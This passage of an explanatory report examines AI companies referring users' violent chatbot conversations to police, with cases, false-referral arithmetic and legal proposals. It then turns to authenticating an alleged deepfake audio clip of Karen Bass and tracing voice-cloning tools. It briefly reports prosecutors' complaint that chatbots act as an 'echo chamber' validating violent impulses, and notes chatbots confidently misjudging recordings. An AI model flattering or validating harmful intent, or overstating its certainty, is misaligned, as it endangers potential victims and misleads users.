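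His lawyer later said he owned no guns, so he may have invented part of what he told ChatGPT, but the harassment was real. The Daily Wire, a conservative news site that draws on reporting by the Palm Beach Post, reports that the woman had blocked him on several platforms and that he kept reaching her through disposable phone numbers. Once, while she was inside her gym, he sent her a message with only the gym's name. Deputies arrested him in May on charges that included aggravated stalking and written threats to kill. He pleaded guilty, and the court sentenced him to eight years of probation, with an electronic monitor for two of them.

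The deputy who read the analyst's messages saw a pattern of rehearsal and planning rather than emotional outbursts. But the logs contained only the analyst's side of the conversation. Without ChatGPT's replies, nobody can tell whether it tried to calm him or asked questions that drew out more detail. A defence lawyer, reporter or regulator should ask for the full conversation.

The timing was also less reassuring than the outcome. In one message he promised to kill her by the end of the month. If he wrote it in March, the deadline passed weeks before the arrest. The delay could have been at OpenAI, the FBI or the sheriff's office. A threshold based on imminence accomplishes little if the steps after it take two months.

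The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry, *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), describes the referral as having plausibly prevented harm. That summary is AI-generated, and nobody can know whether he would have killed her. It is much safer to make the smaller claim that the referral led to charges for stalking that was already happening.

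### An arrest in Brazil

BBC Mundo's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo* presents the arrest of a Brazilian farmer as a case in which a chatbot identified a possible threat before any crime took place. For almost two months, the man exchanged messages with ChatGPT that the police describe as plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. The police also believe he discussed attacks on schools, churches and officers.

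Two of the messages that BBC Mundo quotes call for different responses. In one, the farmer wrote that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his son, and that the person had refused because the boy was a child. If this is true, he acted outside the chat, and the police could try to find the person he approached. In the other, he asked where his desire to kill people came from and said he liked seeing another person suffer. This is disturbing, but it is also something one would want a man to tell a psychiatrist.

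The arrest doesn't prove that the father was dangerous, and even detailed thoughts about a crime may not amount to a crime that prosecutors can charge. The police had good reason to step in quickly because a child might have been at risk. It is less clear that they needed to arrest the father to protect the boy, if they could have kept the two apart while doctors examined him.

### The banned account and Tumbler Ridge

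OpenAI banned the future Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT account months before the shooting. Eight people, six of them children, died in the attack in the small British Columbia town on February 10, 2026. The Wikipedia article *Deaths linked to chatbots* attributes the ban to troubling posts with scenarios of gun violence. *Anthropic's new privacy policy* recounts that members of OpenAI's safety team reportedly pushed to call the authorities, but the company only shut the account. Families of the victims have sued for negligence.

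This is the strongest case for referring more people. The software flagged the account and some of the staff reportedly recognised the danger, so the failure came at the last step. When a company bans someone as too dangerous to have an account but doesn't refer them, it also stops seeing what they write, unless its checks catch them opening a new account.

Still, the attack was months away, so it would have been difficult to meet a requirement that the risk be imminent. People who plan over a long period will tend to fall below such a threshold when there is the most opportunity to stop them. Whether a referral would have saved anyone depends on what the Canadian police could have done with it. They might have interviewed the person or looked for guns in the home, but they might equally have filed a report about violent scenarios typed into a chatbot and taken no further action.

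### How many referrals would be mistakes

The published cases give little idea of how often companies get this wrong, but some arithmetic shows how hard it is to get right. Take a company with a billion users, and assume the following for one year:

- One user in a million types a real plan for violence. That makes 1,000 people.
- The company refers 90% of them, or 900.
- It wrongly refers one in 100,000 of the users who mean nothing. That makes about 10,000.

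Every figure except the size of the user base is invented, and the user base is a round number. The company would make about 10,900 referrals, of which 10,000, or 92%, would concern people who meant nothing. The general formula for the share of referrals that are correct is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the proportion of users with a real plan, s is the proportion of those whom the company refers, and f is the proportion of harmless users whom it refers by mistake.

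Harmless people outnumber the others by a million to one, so even with an error rate of one in 100,000, which leaves 99.999% of harmless people alone, the company would report at least ten harmless people for each of the others it reported. Human reviewers would also have to be very good to achieve that rate. If the software flagged one harmless user in 1,000, reviewers would receive a million such conversations a year, about 2,700 a day, and would have to clear 99 out of every 100.

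A lower threshold catches more real plans and more harmless people. The table assumes a plausible set of values for three thresholds.

| Threshold | Real plans referred, out of 1,000 | Harmless people referred | Share of referrals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 1,000 | 59% |
| Middle | 900 | 10,000 | 92% |
| Low | 990 | 100,000 | 99% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 200 more real plans but adds 9,000 mistakes, or 45 for each plan. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches only 90 more plans and adds 90,000 mistakes, or 1,000 for each plan. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the pattern is likely to be similar in practice, because the high threshold already catches the clearest cases and the remaining ones are more ambiguous.

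These results depend heavily on how common real plans are assumed to be. If they were ten times as common, the middle threshold would produce 9,000 correct referrals and about 10,000 mistaken ones, so just over half would be wrong. "Meant nothing" is also too crude a category, because many people who will never hurt anyone are still in serious trouble. *OpenAI Data Shows 560,000 ChatGPT Users Flag Signs of Psychosis Every Week* (Vaswani, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Such signs are not evidence of a plan to attack anybody. But if even a small fraction of these users write something that looks threatening, reviewers will see many such messages, and most of the people who wrote them will need medical care more than a police investigation.

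The police can distinguish real plans from harmless talk much better if they treat a referral as a reason to look for other evidence. Suppose they find something outside the chat, such as harassment of the target or the recent purchase of a gun, in half of the real cases and for one harmless person in a hundred. Of the 10,900 people referred at the middle threshold, 450 with real plans and 100 without would remain under suspicion. More than 80% of those remaining would then have real plans, compared with 8% before the check. The analyst in Florida would have been among them because of the stalking. But the check would miss the other 450 people with real plans, so the police couldn't simply close every case in which it turned up nothing.

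### What the companies count

OpenAI could replace some of these assumptions with real numbers. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments between January and June 2026. There had been 10 in the previous six months, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of them. In an emergency request the police come to the company, usually because they already know about a danger, so these figures are not counts of referrals. The rule for answering emergency requests is also separate from the rule for referrals. OpenAI (2026) requires a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury.

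*Trust & transparency* also lists 126,597 reports of child exploitation that OpenAI made in those six months to the US clearing house for such reports. It gives no figure for the threats that OpenAI reported to the police on its own initiative. Even a total would be useful, because it would set an upper limit on the number of mistaken referrals. If a company with a billion users made 500 referrals a year, it could have wrongly referred at most one user in two million that year.

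News stories are a poor substitute for such a total. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to a Tom's Hardware article whose headline counts the case as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August. But journalists mostly learn of a referral when it ends in an arrest. If officers visit someone who turns out to be writing a novel, and then leave, there will probably be no story, and the error rate can't be known without counting those cases.

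### The case for referring more people

On December 3, 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, a coalition of American prosecutors, wrote to about ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Character.AI. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that 21 prosecutors signed, including the chief prosecutors of Denver, Seattle and every borough of New York City. They complained that many companies ignore "clear red flags" and fail to alert the police to serious risks.

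The prosecutors want humans to review high-risk conversations that involve firearms, and companies to refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams. They want a chatbot to switch to a "crisis protocol" when a user shows both an interest in guns and violent or suicidal intent, and the user shouldn't be able to turn it off by calling the conversation a role-play. They also want chatbots to withhold information that could help with a shooting, and companies to publish their firearm policies in one place and keep auditing them.

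The letters point out that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police when users indicate a plan to harm others. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement in April that it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks, because OpenAI decides which risks meet that standard and can change the statement at any time.

A California lawsuit gives a specific example of what worries the prosecutors. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman identified as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI shut down her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that human reviewers restored it the next day. The account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting. She says she then reported him herself, and that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious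 and troubling" but took no action. He was later charged with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. These are one side's allegations. If they are accurate, the software was right to flag the account, and the human reviewers, who are supposed to correct the software's mistakes, were wrong to restore it.

AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) cites a May 2 Wall Street Journal story in which some OpenAI employees gave similar warnings about the company's failures to report violence.

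The reasoning behind all this is that a needless police visit is unpleasant, but a missed attack can kill eight people. On that view, it could be acceptable for even 92% of referrals to be mistaken.

Critics make a good point that hindsight makes the choice look easier than it was. Before a shooting, the attacker's account is one of many that have been flagged, and the company would have to refer all the others that look equally bad. The police also have limited time. If they received 100,000 reports a year and nearly all of them led nowhere, officers would start to treat them as routine and could leave unread a warning of another shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge.

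### The case for caution

Al-Sibai described an angry reaction when people learned in 2025 that OpenAI scanned conversations and might call the police. *Anthropic's new privacy policy* develops the objection, arguing that the company itself applies standards such as "reasonably necessary", with no judge involved. The July policy also allows disclosure for "illegal activity", which covers whatever the government of the day has made illegal. A process built to stop school shooters could work just as well for finding a journalist's sources or an activist's plans.

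Supporters of more referrals can answer that this is an argument for a narrow rule, not necessarily for a high threshold. A company could readily refer threats of violence and still refuse to volunteer anything about protest or journalism. That is a fair point, but Anthropic's current clause is broader because it also covers serious harm to property, which could include some kinds of protest.

Wrongful arrest is a more immediate worry. McArthur (2022), in *Felony or free speech*, found that at least two dozen children in Lee County had been arrested since the start of 2020 under the law later used to charge the Florida woman. One boy at the end of fifth grade faced a felony charge over a text to a friend that he said was a joke. The consequences of a referral can therefore depend on who receives it. Reviewers elsewhere may think they are asking for a welfare check when the local practice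 is to arrest first.

Police should check before they arrest, and the calculation above shows how much this could help. But a company can't make them do it and can only consider their likely response when it decides what to send and to whom. The prosecutors' suggestion of using crisis teams instead of the police is therefore helpful, particularly for people who seem more ill than dangerous.

People with frightening thoughts may also stop confiding in chatbots if they know that doing so could lead to a police visit, and then nobody gets a chance to calm them down or steer them to a doctor. Those who really are planning violence can switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company sees the conversation. Companies would then mostly be monitoring people who were never a danger.

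Both effects are hard to measure, because someone who decides not to type a message leaves no record of it. The second effect looks weaker than it sounds. The analyst typed his plans into one of the best-known chatbots months after OpenAI had announced that it might call the police, so evidently plenty of people who make threats don't take precautions. The first effect is harder to dismiss, but its size depends partly on how a chatbot responds to a confession. If the chatbot mostly agrees with whatever the user says, less is lost when the user stays silent. The prosecutors made a similar complaint, that chatbots form an "echo chamber" which can validate an impulse to hurt someone.

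On balance, Tumbler Ridge is a good reason to weaken the imminence requirement for people who show sustained and specific planning, but not to refer everyone who writes something violent to the police. The most useful additional evidence is a named target, repeated planning, or steps taken outside the chat, because these are much rarer among people who are only venting.

### Whether the law should decide

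As of May 2026, AI Law Wiki said chatbot companies had no clear legal obligation to report violence that users say they are planning. It expected the employees' complaints to increase interest in Congress, where there were already proposals for AI safety reporting. Such proposals don't necessarily create a duty to report individual users. A company might have to tell a regulator about dangerous failures of its models without having to report a man who has described killing his former girlfriend.

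The pressure so far has come from lawsuits and a criminal investigation in Florida. Florida's Attorney General's Office (2026) announced in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* a subpoena for all of OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats to harm others, from March 2024 to April 2026. If those documents become public, they should show how reviewers applied the threshold, which the company's blog posts do not.

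A duty to report could be modeled on the rules for therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Supporters can reasonably argue that a company that invites people to confide in its product should owe a potential victim no less.

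But a therapist has met the patient, can ask another question and may face this decision a few times in a career. A company with a billion users would face it thousands of times a day, mostly about strangers. If a law punished the company for failing to report an attack but not for a mistaken referral, its lawyers would tell it to report almost everything, and its policy would move towards the bottom row of the table. A law could counter this by limiting the duty to specific threats against identifiable people, letting companies refer users to a crisis team instead of the police, and requiring them to publish how many users they referred and how many of those cases came to nothing.

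## Testing whether a racist recording is real

With a leaked recording, it may be unclear whether the person ever said the words. There is rarely such doubt about a threat typed into a chatbot, because the company has the log. Authentication should start with the easiest steps: find the earliest copy, trace where it first appeared, check the claimed occasion, compare the voice with known speech and look for edits. Detection software and forensic experts should come after that, because their results are hard to interpret if nobody knows where the file came from.

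### What is known about the Bass clip

On December 3, VeniceIntel posted a 23-second clip on X, purportedly of Karen Bass. According to MyNewsLA, the voice says that Los Angeles "can afford to lose a few gardeners and cooks" because "the next batch of illegals" will replace them. John Alle, founder of the Santa Monica Coalition, shared the clip and said that multiple AI sources had verified it. The next morning, the conservative site RedState published Weiss (2026), *Karen Bass Silent As Alleged Audio on Replacing Gardeners*. Bass denied the remarks later that day, and readers can't judge whether the clip is real from a silence of less than a day.

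"It is AI-generated," Bass said in the statement Newsroom America published. She knows whether she said the words, but not necessarily how somebody made the clip. An impressionist or an editor with old recordings could also have produced it, and she cited no test that ruled out either. So her denial is better evidence that the clip is fake than that AI was involved.

Alle's claim is harder to assess because MyNewsLA doesn't identify the AI sources, the file they examined or the scores they gave. If the sources were chatbots, their answers are very weak evidence, since a chatbot can confidently call a recording real or fake without being able to analyse it. As of December 5, no forensic examiner seems to have published a finding on the clip.

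### Finding the earliest copy

Apps change a file when people forward it, and users may add changes of their own. In March 2025 a fake recording of Vice President JD Vance complaining about Elon Musk went viral. PolitiFact traced it to TikTok and found that some accounts on X seemed to have added distortion when they reposted it. An examiner with only one of those later copies could not have told the original flaws from the added ones.

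In the Bass case, the post on X is only the earliest public copy. A reporter should ask VeniceIntel for the file it received, the message that came with it and the name of the sender, even if the account will share the name only in confidence.

There may also be a longer recording. The passage that MyNewsLA quotes starts in the middle of a sentence about University of California campuses. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, its 45 words would take 18 of the clip's 23 seconds. The other five seconds could be pauses or words that the article left out. But a forger could have started mid-sentence to make the clip sound like an excerpt. If a longer version exists, it would probably reveal more than any test of the 23 seconds.

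### Tracing where it first appeared

The people who posted the Vance audio never explained how they obtained a private conversation, and PolitiFact counted this as a sign that the audio wasn't authentic. It is a fairly weak sign, because people who leak genuine recordings also have good reasons to hide.

A dispute in Michigan shows how confusing it can be to trace a recording. In *The mystery behind an audio clip that helped upend a Senate race*, Goodwin (2026) followed a 25-second clip of a voice identified as Jeremy Moss, a Jewish state senator running for Congress. The speaker says the entire purpose of his campaign is to secure continued American support for Israel. The clip surfaced in November 2025 on a Reddit forum that used the name of TrackAIPAC, a group opposed to the pro-Israel lobby, but the group said the forum was an impostor. Few people heard the clip until July 2026, when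 Moss's opponent in the Democratic primary posted it on X. She refused to discuss where it came from.

Another political group then posted the clip with captions that quote the speaker as saying Israel uses the United States as a "pawn". Nobody says this in the recording, but the captioned version got at least 1.5 million views. Anyone who checks a clip should cover the captions and transcribe it from the sound.

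### Checking the claimed occasion

A recording is much easier to check if somebody says when and where it was made. In June 2024 someone posted a TikTok video that they said contained leaked audio of President Biden's interview with the special counsel Robert Hur. Check Your Fact's *TikTok Video Falsely Claims Audio of Biden-Hur Interview Leaked* (2024) compared the audio with the official transcript. Both mentioned "front-office staff", but the rest of the audio didn't match. The shared phrase suggests that whoever made the fake had read the transcript.

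Dates can also expose a fake. In January 2026, just after the United States captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, Facebook users shared "leaked" audio of President Trump talking about Venezuela and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Briceño (2026), in *This isn't leaked audio of Donald Trump talking about Epstein and Venezuela*, found that the audio had been on TikTok since November. Somebody had made the first part with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and a later part was real speech from another occasion. A detector that gave the whole file one score could have missed this mix of fake and real speech.

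The published accounts of the Bass clip give no date, place or listener, so nobody can check it against her diary or ask someone else who was in the room. Such checks were possible for the genuine racist recording of Los Angeles council members. In October 2022 the Los Angeles Times reported on leaked audio of Nury Martinez, then president of the City Council, talking with two other council members and a labor leader. Martinez compared a colleague's young Black son to a monkey. This recording had also appeared on Reddit, from an anonymous user, but it came from a specific meeting, held a year earlier to discuss new council districts, and the four people present could confirm or deny it. Martinez apologised and resigned from the council within days, which was stronger evidence that the recording was real than software analysis could have provided.

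The 2022 recording is also a reason not to rely on whether the words seem in character. Bass said the rhetoric in the clip was offensive to communities she had spent her career fighting for. Her record makes it less likely that she made the remarks, but Martinez's public speeches wouldn't have led anyone to expect what Martinez said in private.

### Comparing the voice with known speech

For a comparison, an examiner needs recordings that are certainly of Bass, preferably from a similar setting. Alle has a phone call with her, which is a better match for a private remark than her speeches are. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Recorded call with LA Mayor Karen Bass resurfaces* describes about 90 seconds of the call, which Alle recorded on January 4, 2025, three days before the Palisades fire. Alle says he warned her about wind and fire. Her campaign agreed that the conversation took place but said it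 was about law enforcement in MacArthur Park.

The campaign could have called the recording of the earlier phone call fake and didn't, which gives Bass's denial of the December clip slightly more weight. But the earlier recording does little to support the December clip, because Alle was a party to the phone call and vouched for the clip by citing AI tools.

An examiner can compare the voice in the clip with genuine recordings of the supposed speaker, either by listening to accent, pitch and rhythm or by using software that converts each voice into a set of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how close the two are. A poor match would suggest an impressionist or a crude clone. But voice clones are designed to copy the features being compared, so a good match wouldn't show that the clip is real.

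Listeners have the same difficulty. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial product from ElevenLabs, the company whose software produced the fake Biden robocall. In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. They judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They rarely confused two different people with similar voices, so they weren't just answering "same" every time.

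A clip's resemblance to Bass is almost no evidence that she is speaking. A clone would pass as her 80% of the time, so even if listeners recognised every genuine recording, the resemblance would multiply the odds that the clip is real by only 1 / 0.8, or 1.25.

In the other experiment, 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They were right about 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones. Suppose a clip is equally likely to be real or cloned, and one such listener calls it real. The chance that it is real rises from 50% to only 63%:

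0.674 / (0.674 + 0.392) = 0.63

where 0.392 is the share of clones that listeners wrongly called real.

People who know Bass well might do better than these listeners, who were judging strangers. But the listeners were paying close attention and knew some voices were fake, unlike most people scrolling through X. Earlier experiments that Barrington and colleagues cite found accuracies of 70% to 80%, but with older or less capable cloning software. The technology has improved since 2024.

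Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. Everyone correctly identified six recordings. All six were real, and five were unscripted, with audible mouth clicks and plenty of "um" and "ah". Many participants said they listened for background noise, but it made no significant difference to accuracy. A 23-second clip contains little speech to judge, and an "um" doesn't guarantee that the speaker is human.

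### Looking for edits

Signs of editing in a genuine recording include a sudden change in background hum, an echo that differs between two words, and a break in rhythm where somebody has removed part of a sentence. The examiner should also search for the same phrases in the speaker's public recordings, in case somebody copied them from there.

Fully synthetic speech can have different flaws. In February 2026 a two-minute clip circulated in which a supposed victim of Epstein accused Bill and Hillary Clinton of abuse. For *This isn't 'newly leaked' audio from an Epstein victim about the Clintons*, Briceño and Tuquero (2026) asked several experts to examine it. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, noticed 13 seconds without an audible breath and sentences that ended in abrupt silence, without the faint room sound that normally lingers. Hafiz Malik of the University of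 Michigan–Dearborn doubted that a person would talk for two minutes at the same speed without a pause.

These signs are useful when present, but their absence is much weaker evidence that a recording is real, particularly in a short clip, because newer software may produce convincing breaths and pauses.

Metadata, the technical information stored with a file, can also help. In the Moss case, it suggested that the clip was recorded on an iPhone. That fits a genuine leak, but metadata can't establish whose voice the phone recorded or whether the voice was human.

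### How well detection software works

A detector is usually a model trained on many real and synthetic clips to find differences between them. It tends to work well on voices made by programs like those in its training data and much less well on others. *Synthetic Audio Detectors Put to the Test*, from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), says journalists still have no reliable tool because there are many ways to synthesise speech and each may need its own detector. DW tried three detectors and recommends using such tools alongside ordinary verification.

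Laboratory scores can greatly overstate how well detectors work on real-world deepfakes. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024, including 56.5 hours of audio, and ran detectors on them. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a more suspicious score than a random genuine clip. Guessing gives 50%. The leading freely available audio detectors had an AUC 48% lower than on earlier benchmarks, a fall large enough to take a nearly perfect detector to about the level of guessing. Commercial products did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

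The results from 2026 are less precise but don't suggest that the problem has gone away. OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* summarises a study by the fact-checking agency Agência Lupa and FAAP, a Brazilian university. The study found at least 40 viral political videos and images made with AI between February and June 2026, and detection tools frequently failed to identify them. The summary, which was written by AI, gives no failure rate and doesn't report results for voices separately. It is good evidence that detectors miss material that matters in an election, but it doesn't show how likely a detector is to be wrong about Bass.

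Hany Farid, one of the researchers in the listening experiments, has spent much of his career building detectors. WFAE's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports that by July he was saying deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had created. Farid's company sells detection, so he has little commercial reason to exaggerate this.

Companies that sell voice cloning can also check whether a clip came from their own software. Briceño and Tuquero checked the Epstein clip with ElevenLabs' tool, which rated it very likely to have been made with the company's software. A positive result like this is strong evidence, but a negative one at most rules out that company's software.

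### Why three detectors that agree may be weak evidence

Alle claims that several AI sources verified the Bass clip. Whether that is stronger evidence than verification by one source depends on how often the sources make the same mistakes.

Suppose three detectors each label 90% of 1,000 genuine clips as real, but also 20% of 1,000 clones. A reporter runs all three on a clip, and all three label it real. The table shows what this would mean under different assumptions, all invented for the example.

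| Assumption | Genuine clips that all three call real | Clones that all three call real | Chance that such a clip is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detectors make unrelated mistakes | 729 | 8 | 99% |
| The detectors make the same mistakes | 900 | 200 | 82% |
| The same mistakes, and the clones come from a new program that fools the detectors 80% of the time | 900 | 800 | 53% |

If the detectors' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that a clone fools all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they make the same mistakes, a clone that fools one fools all of them, so the reporter learns no more from three detectors than from one, which would also have given 82%. If the cloning program is new to all the detectors, their agreement is hardly more reliable than a coin toss.

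Real detectors probably fall between the top two rows when tested on familiar clones. Developers often train them on the same public collections of fakes, and a low-quality copy of a clip can cause errors in all of them. It is therefore better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as one detector, a search for the original file and a witness to the conversation, than to add a fourth detector.

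The table also assumes that half of all unexplained "leaks" are genuine. If nine out of ten were fake, the agreement in the middle row would leave only a 33% chance that the clip was real.

People can also choose which results to mention. V.S. Subrahmanian and Marco Postiglione of Northwestern University ran 83 detection algorithms on the Epstein clip, and 67 rated it more likely fake than real. The other 16 did not, though other evidence strongly suggests the clip is fake. Someone who picked three of the 83 at random would have less than a 1% chance of picking only from those 16. But someone who kept trying tools until three gave the desired answer could truthfully say that multiple AI tools had failed to find a fake. A reporter should therefore ask Alle for every tool he tried, including any that disagreed.

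### What independent experts can settle

Experts can examine the file, choose suitable tests and explain why tools disagree. They should work from the earliest copy, without payment from either side, and preferably without knowing what other experts concluded. Even then, they may not be able to determine whether the recording is real.

According to Goodwin, Farid analysed the Moss clip with his company's model and found no sign of AI, and it didn't sound spliced to him either. Henk van Ess, an investigator who specialises in AI-generated content, found that the commercial detector Hive hadn't flagged it, and ElevenLabs said its software hadn't made it. But neither Farid nor van Ess could authenticate the clip, and neither compared it biometrically with Moss's voice. Two months earlier Farid had said that new deepfakes could evade his tools, so finding no sign of AI is some evidence that the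 clip is genuine, but far from proof.

Experts had more success with recordings of Palanivel Thiagarajan, who was finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu in April 2023. A political opponent released two clips in which a voice like his accused members of his own party of corruption. Thiagarajan called them fabricated. For *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes*, Christopher (2023) had both clips tested through a network of forensic specialists, who judged the second authentic but couldn't determine whether the first, which was noisier, was too. Calling the recordings as a whole real or fake would therefore have misreported the findings.

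If experts examined the Bass clip, they could reach a similar result. A strong match with a particular cloning program would support her account. If they found no trace of AI, the clip would still need a source, a date or a witness before anyone could call it genuine.

### The liar's dividend

Because fakes exist, a person caught on a genuine recording can call it fake and hope to be believed. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. Goodwin gives a recent example from Florida, where a surveillance camera filmed Representative Randy Fine going through a voter's mailbox. Fine's office confirmed that he was the man in the video, but he later told a reporter, "It might have been an AI video."

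*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as misinformation, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real political scandal, and some then read a response that the researchers had written for the politician. In some versions, the politician cast doubt on the story by suggesting that nobody can tell what is true any more. In others, the politician tried to rally supporters by blaming opponents for spreading misinformation. Other participants saw an apology or no response.

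Both kinds of false claim increased support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal, and worked better than an apology or silence. The claims had little or no effect when participants watched a video of the politician's behaviour. They didn't reduce participants' general trust in the media.

It is unclear what this implies for an audio clip. An audio clip has the politician's own voice, as a video does, but listeners can't see who is speaking or where. The researchers also ran the surveys before cheap voice cloning became widely known, so it may now be easier to dismiss a video too. It would be useful to run an experiment that gave people the same scandal as text, audio and video, with current examples of deepfakes.

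The liar's dividend also hurts people who are telling the truth. A denial is informative only because some people who said the words admit it, as Martinez did. If guilty politicians learned that denial always works, everyone accused would deny the words, and a denial would carry no information. Innocent people like the principal in Pikesville would then find it much harder to be believed. He denied the remarks from the start, and EDRM's *A Deep Dive Into the Pikesville, MD, Racist/Antisemitic Deepfake Audio* recounts that the police eventually backed him.

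Reporters can make a false denial riskier by asking precise questions. Someone who says "I never said that sentence" or "I wasn't there that day" makes a claim that a witness or a longer recording could disprove. Moss said his clip was either edited together or a complete fabrication, and his spokesperson didn't answer when asked whether he denied particular statements in it. Bass was more specific, since she called the whole clip fake.

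### Publishing an uncertain result

News organisations often can't wait for a final answer, and by the time they get one, millions of people may have heard the clip. They can still report accurately if they attribute each claim to the person who made it. For the Bass clip on December 5, a fair summary would be:

- VeniceIntel posted a clip of a voice that sounds like Bass. Its origin, date and setting are unknown.
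- Bass says that it is fake and AI-generated, but has published no test.
- Alle says that AI sources verified it, but the reports don't name them.
- No independent examiner is known to have published a finding.

Both "audio of Bass" and "deepfake of Bass" would be wrong descriptions in a headline. Weiss's "alleged audio" is better, although the rest of the headline is about the remarks and her silence. Somebody had already used AI to imitate the mayoral candidate Nithya Raman that autumn. That makes another fake in Los Angeles more plausible, but it isn't evidence about this file, and it would be wrong to call the clip a fake on that basis.

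An official who warns the public about a fake recording should identify it. Mayor Bass's team posted a warning about a fake clip without describing it or its source, according to MyNewsLA. This avoided repeating the remarks, but a resident who came across a clip couldn't tell whether it was the one the mayor meant. The clip's length, its date and the account that posted it would have been enough to identify it.

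Claire Wardle, a misinformation researcher at Cornell, told Goodwin that voters may give up on finding the truth when nobody can prove a recording real or fake. One way to reduce this risk is to say what evidence would settle the matter. In the Bass case, it could be the original file with an account of how somebody obtained it, a longer recording with a second speaker who confirms the conversation took place, or a cloning company's record of generating the clip.

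## Finding out who made a recording

Proving that a recording is fake usually doesn't reveal who made it. To find that person, investigators can look for traces that voice software left in the sound, follow a phone call back through the companies that carried it, or get records from email, internet and payment companies. A trace in the sound identifies a product, which may have many users, so investigators then need account records to identify the person.

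### Traces of the voice tool

Some voice tools mark the speech they produce with a watermark, a signal that people can't hear but software can detect. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) explains that a watermark can carry a hidden identity or message, which someone can check even if the file has lost its metadata. If the message is only the developer's name, it identifies the product. A developer could also put a different code in each customer's watermarks and look up the account when a fake appears.

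Software checks for a watermark with a statistical test. It calculates a p-value, the probability that speech without the watermark would match the hidden pattern at least this well by chance. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.01, at which the software wrongly flags about one in 100 clips that have no watermark. On speech from a model called CosyVoice3, the paper's baseline method produced a p-value of 0.034, too high to count as a detection. The researchers' own method produced a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, which practically rules out chance.

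Chernin and Fetaya (2026) point out in *CRAW* that existing watermarks often fail after noise removal or after a neural codec has compressed the speech into a short code and generated it again. Both are routine when people store and send audio, so a watermark can be damaged without anyone trying to remove it. Chernin and Fetaya designed a sturdier one, but it only helps if the developer of the voice tool adopts it. A recording with no detectable watermark may still be synthetic, because many tools may not add one and the mark may not have survived.

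If a clip has no watermark, an examiner can compare it with speech from known programs, a task called source tracing. Each program leaves slightly different patterns in the sound, and a classifier can learn to tell them apart. In laboratory tests, the method in *Anchoring the Unknown* (2026) picked the right program 99.76% of the time when the clip came from one it had learned to recognize.

If a clip in a real case comes from a program that is not on the list, a simple classifier will still attribute it to the closest one that is. *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) describes early source tracing as limited to a fixed list in this way. Newer methods can identify a clip as coming from none of the listed programs. When researchers set the method in *Anchoring the Unknown* to accept 95% of clips from known programs, it mistook only about 2% of clips from unknown programs for known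 ones. Those figures come from a research collection, though, and audio detectors have done much worse on recordings from the internet than on laboratory ones.

Researchers are also developing methods that compare two clips and estimate whether the same program made both. This could link a series of fakes before anyone knows which program made them. A match would be more useful in court if an examiner could explain it. *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (2026) tries to make this possible by comparing a clip's spectrogram with typical examples of each program's output, so the examiner can see which parts of the sound matched.

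Even a perfect match identifies only the tool. If a million people have accounts with the company that sells it, any of them could have made the recording, so somebody has to search the company's records for the account that generated those words.

### How carriers trace a call

Caller ID is a poor guide to who placed a call because callers can make it display someone else's number (spoofing). But a call usually passes through several phone companies, and each should have a record of which company handed it over. In a traceback, investigators ask the company that delivered the call where it came from, then ask the next company the same question. TransNexus, which sells software to phone companies, says this continues until they reach the company where the call originated, reach its point of entry into the United States, or can trace it no further.

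The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, has registered the Industry Traceback Group to trace suspected illegal robocalls, according to the FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Requests Information on the Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts* (2026). The group is part of the trade association USTelecom. US law allows carriers to share the call records needed for tracing, according to USTelecom's *For Providers*.

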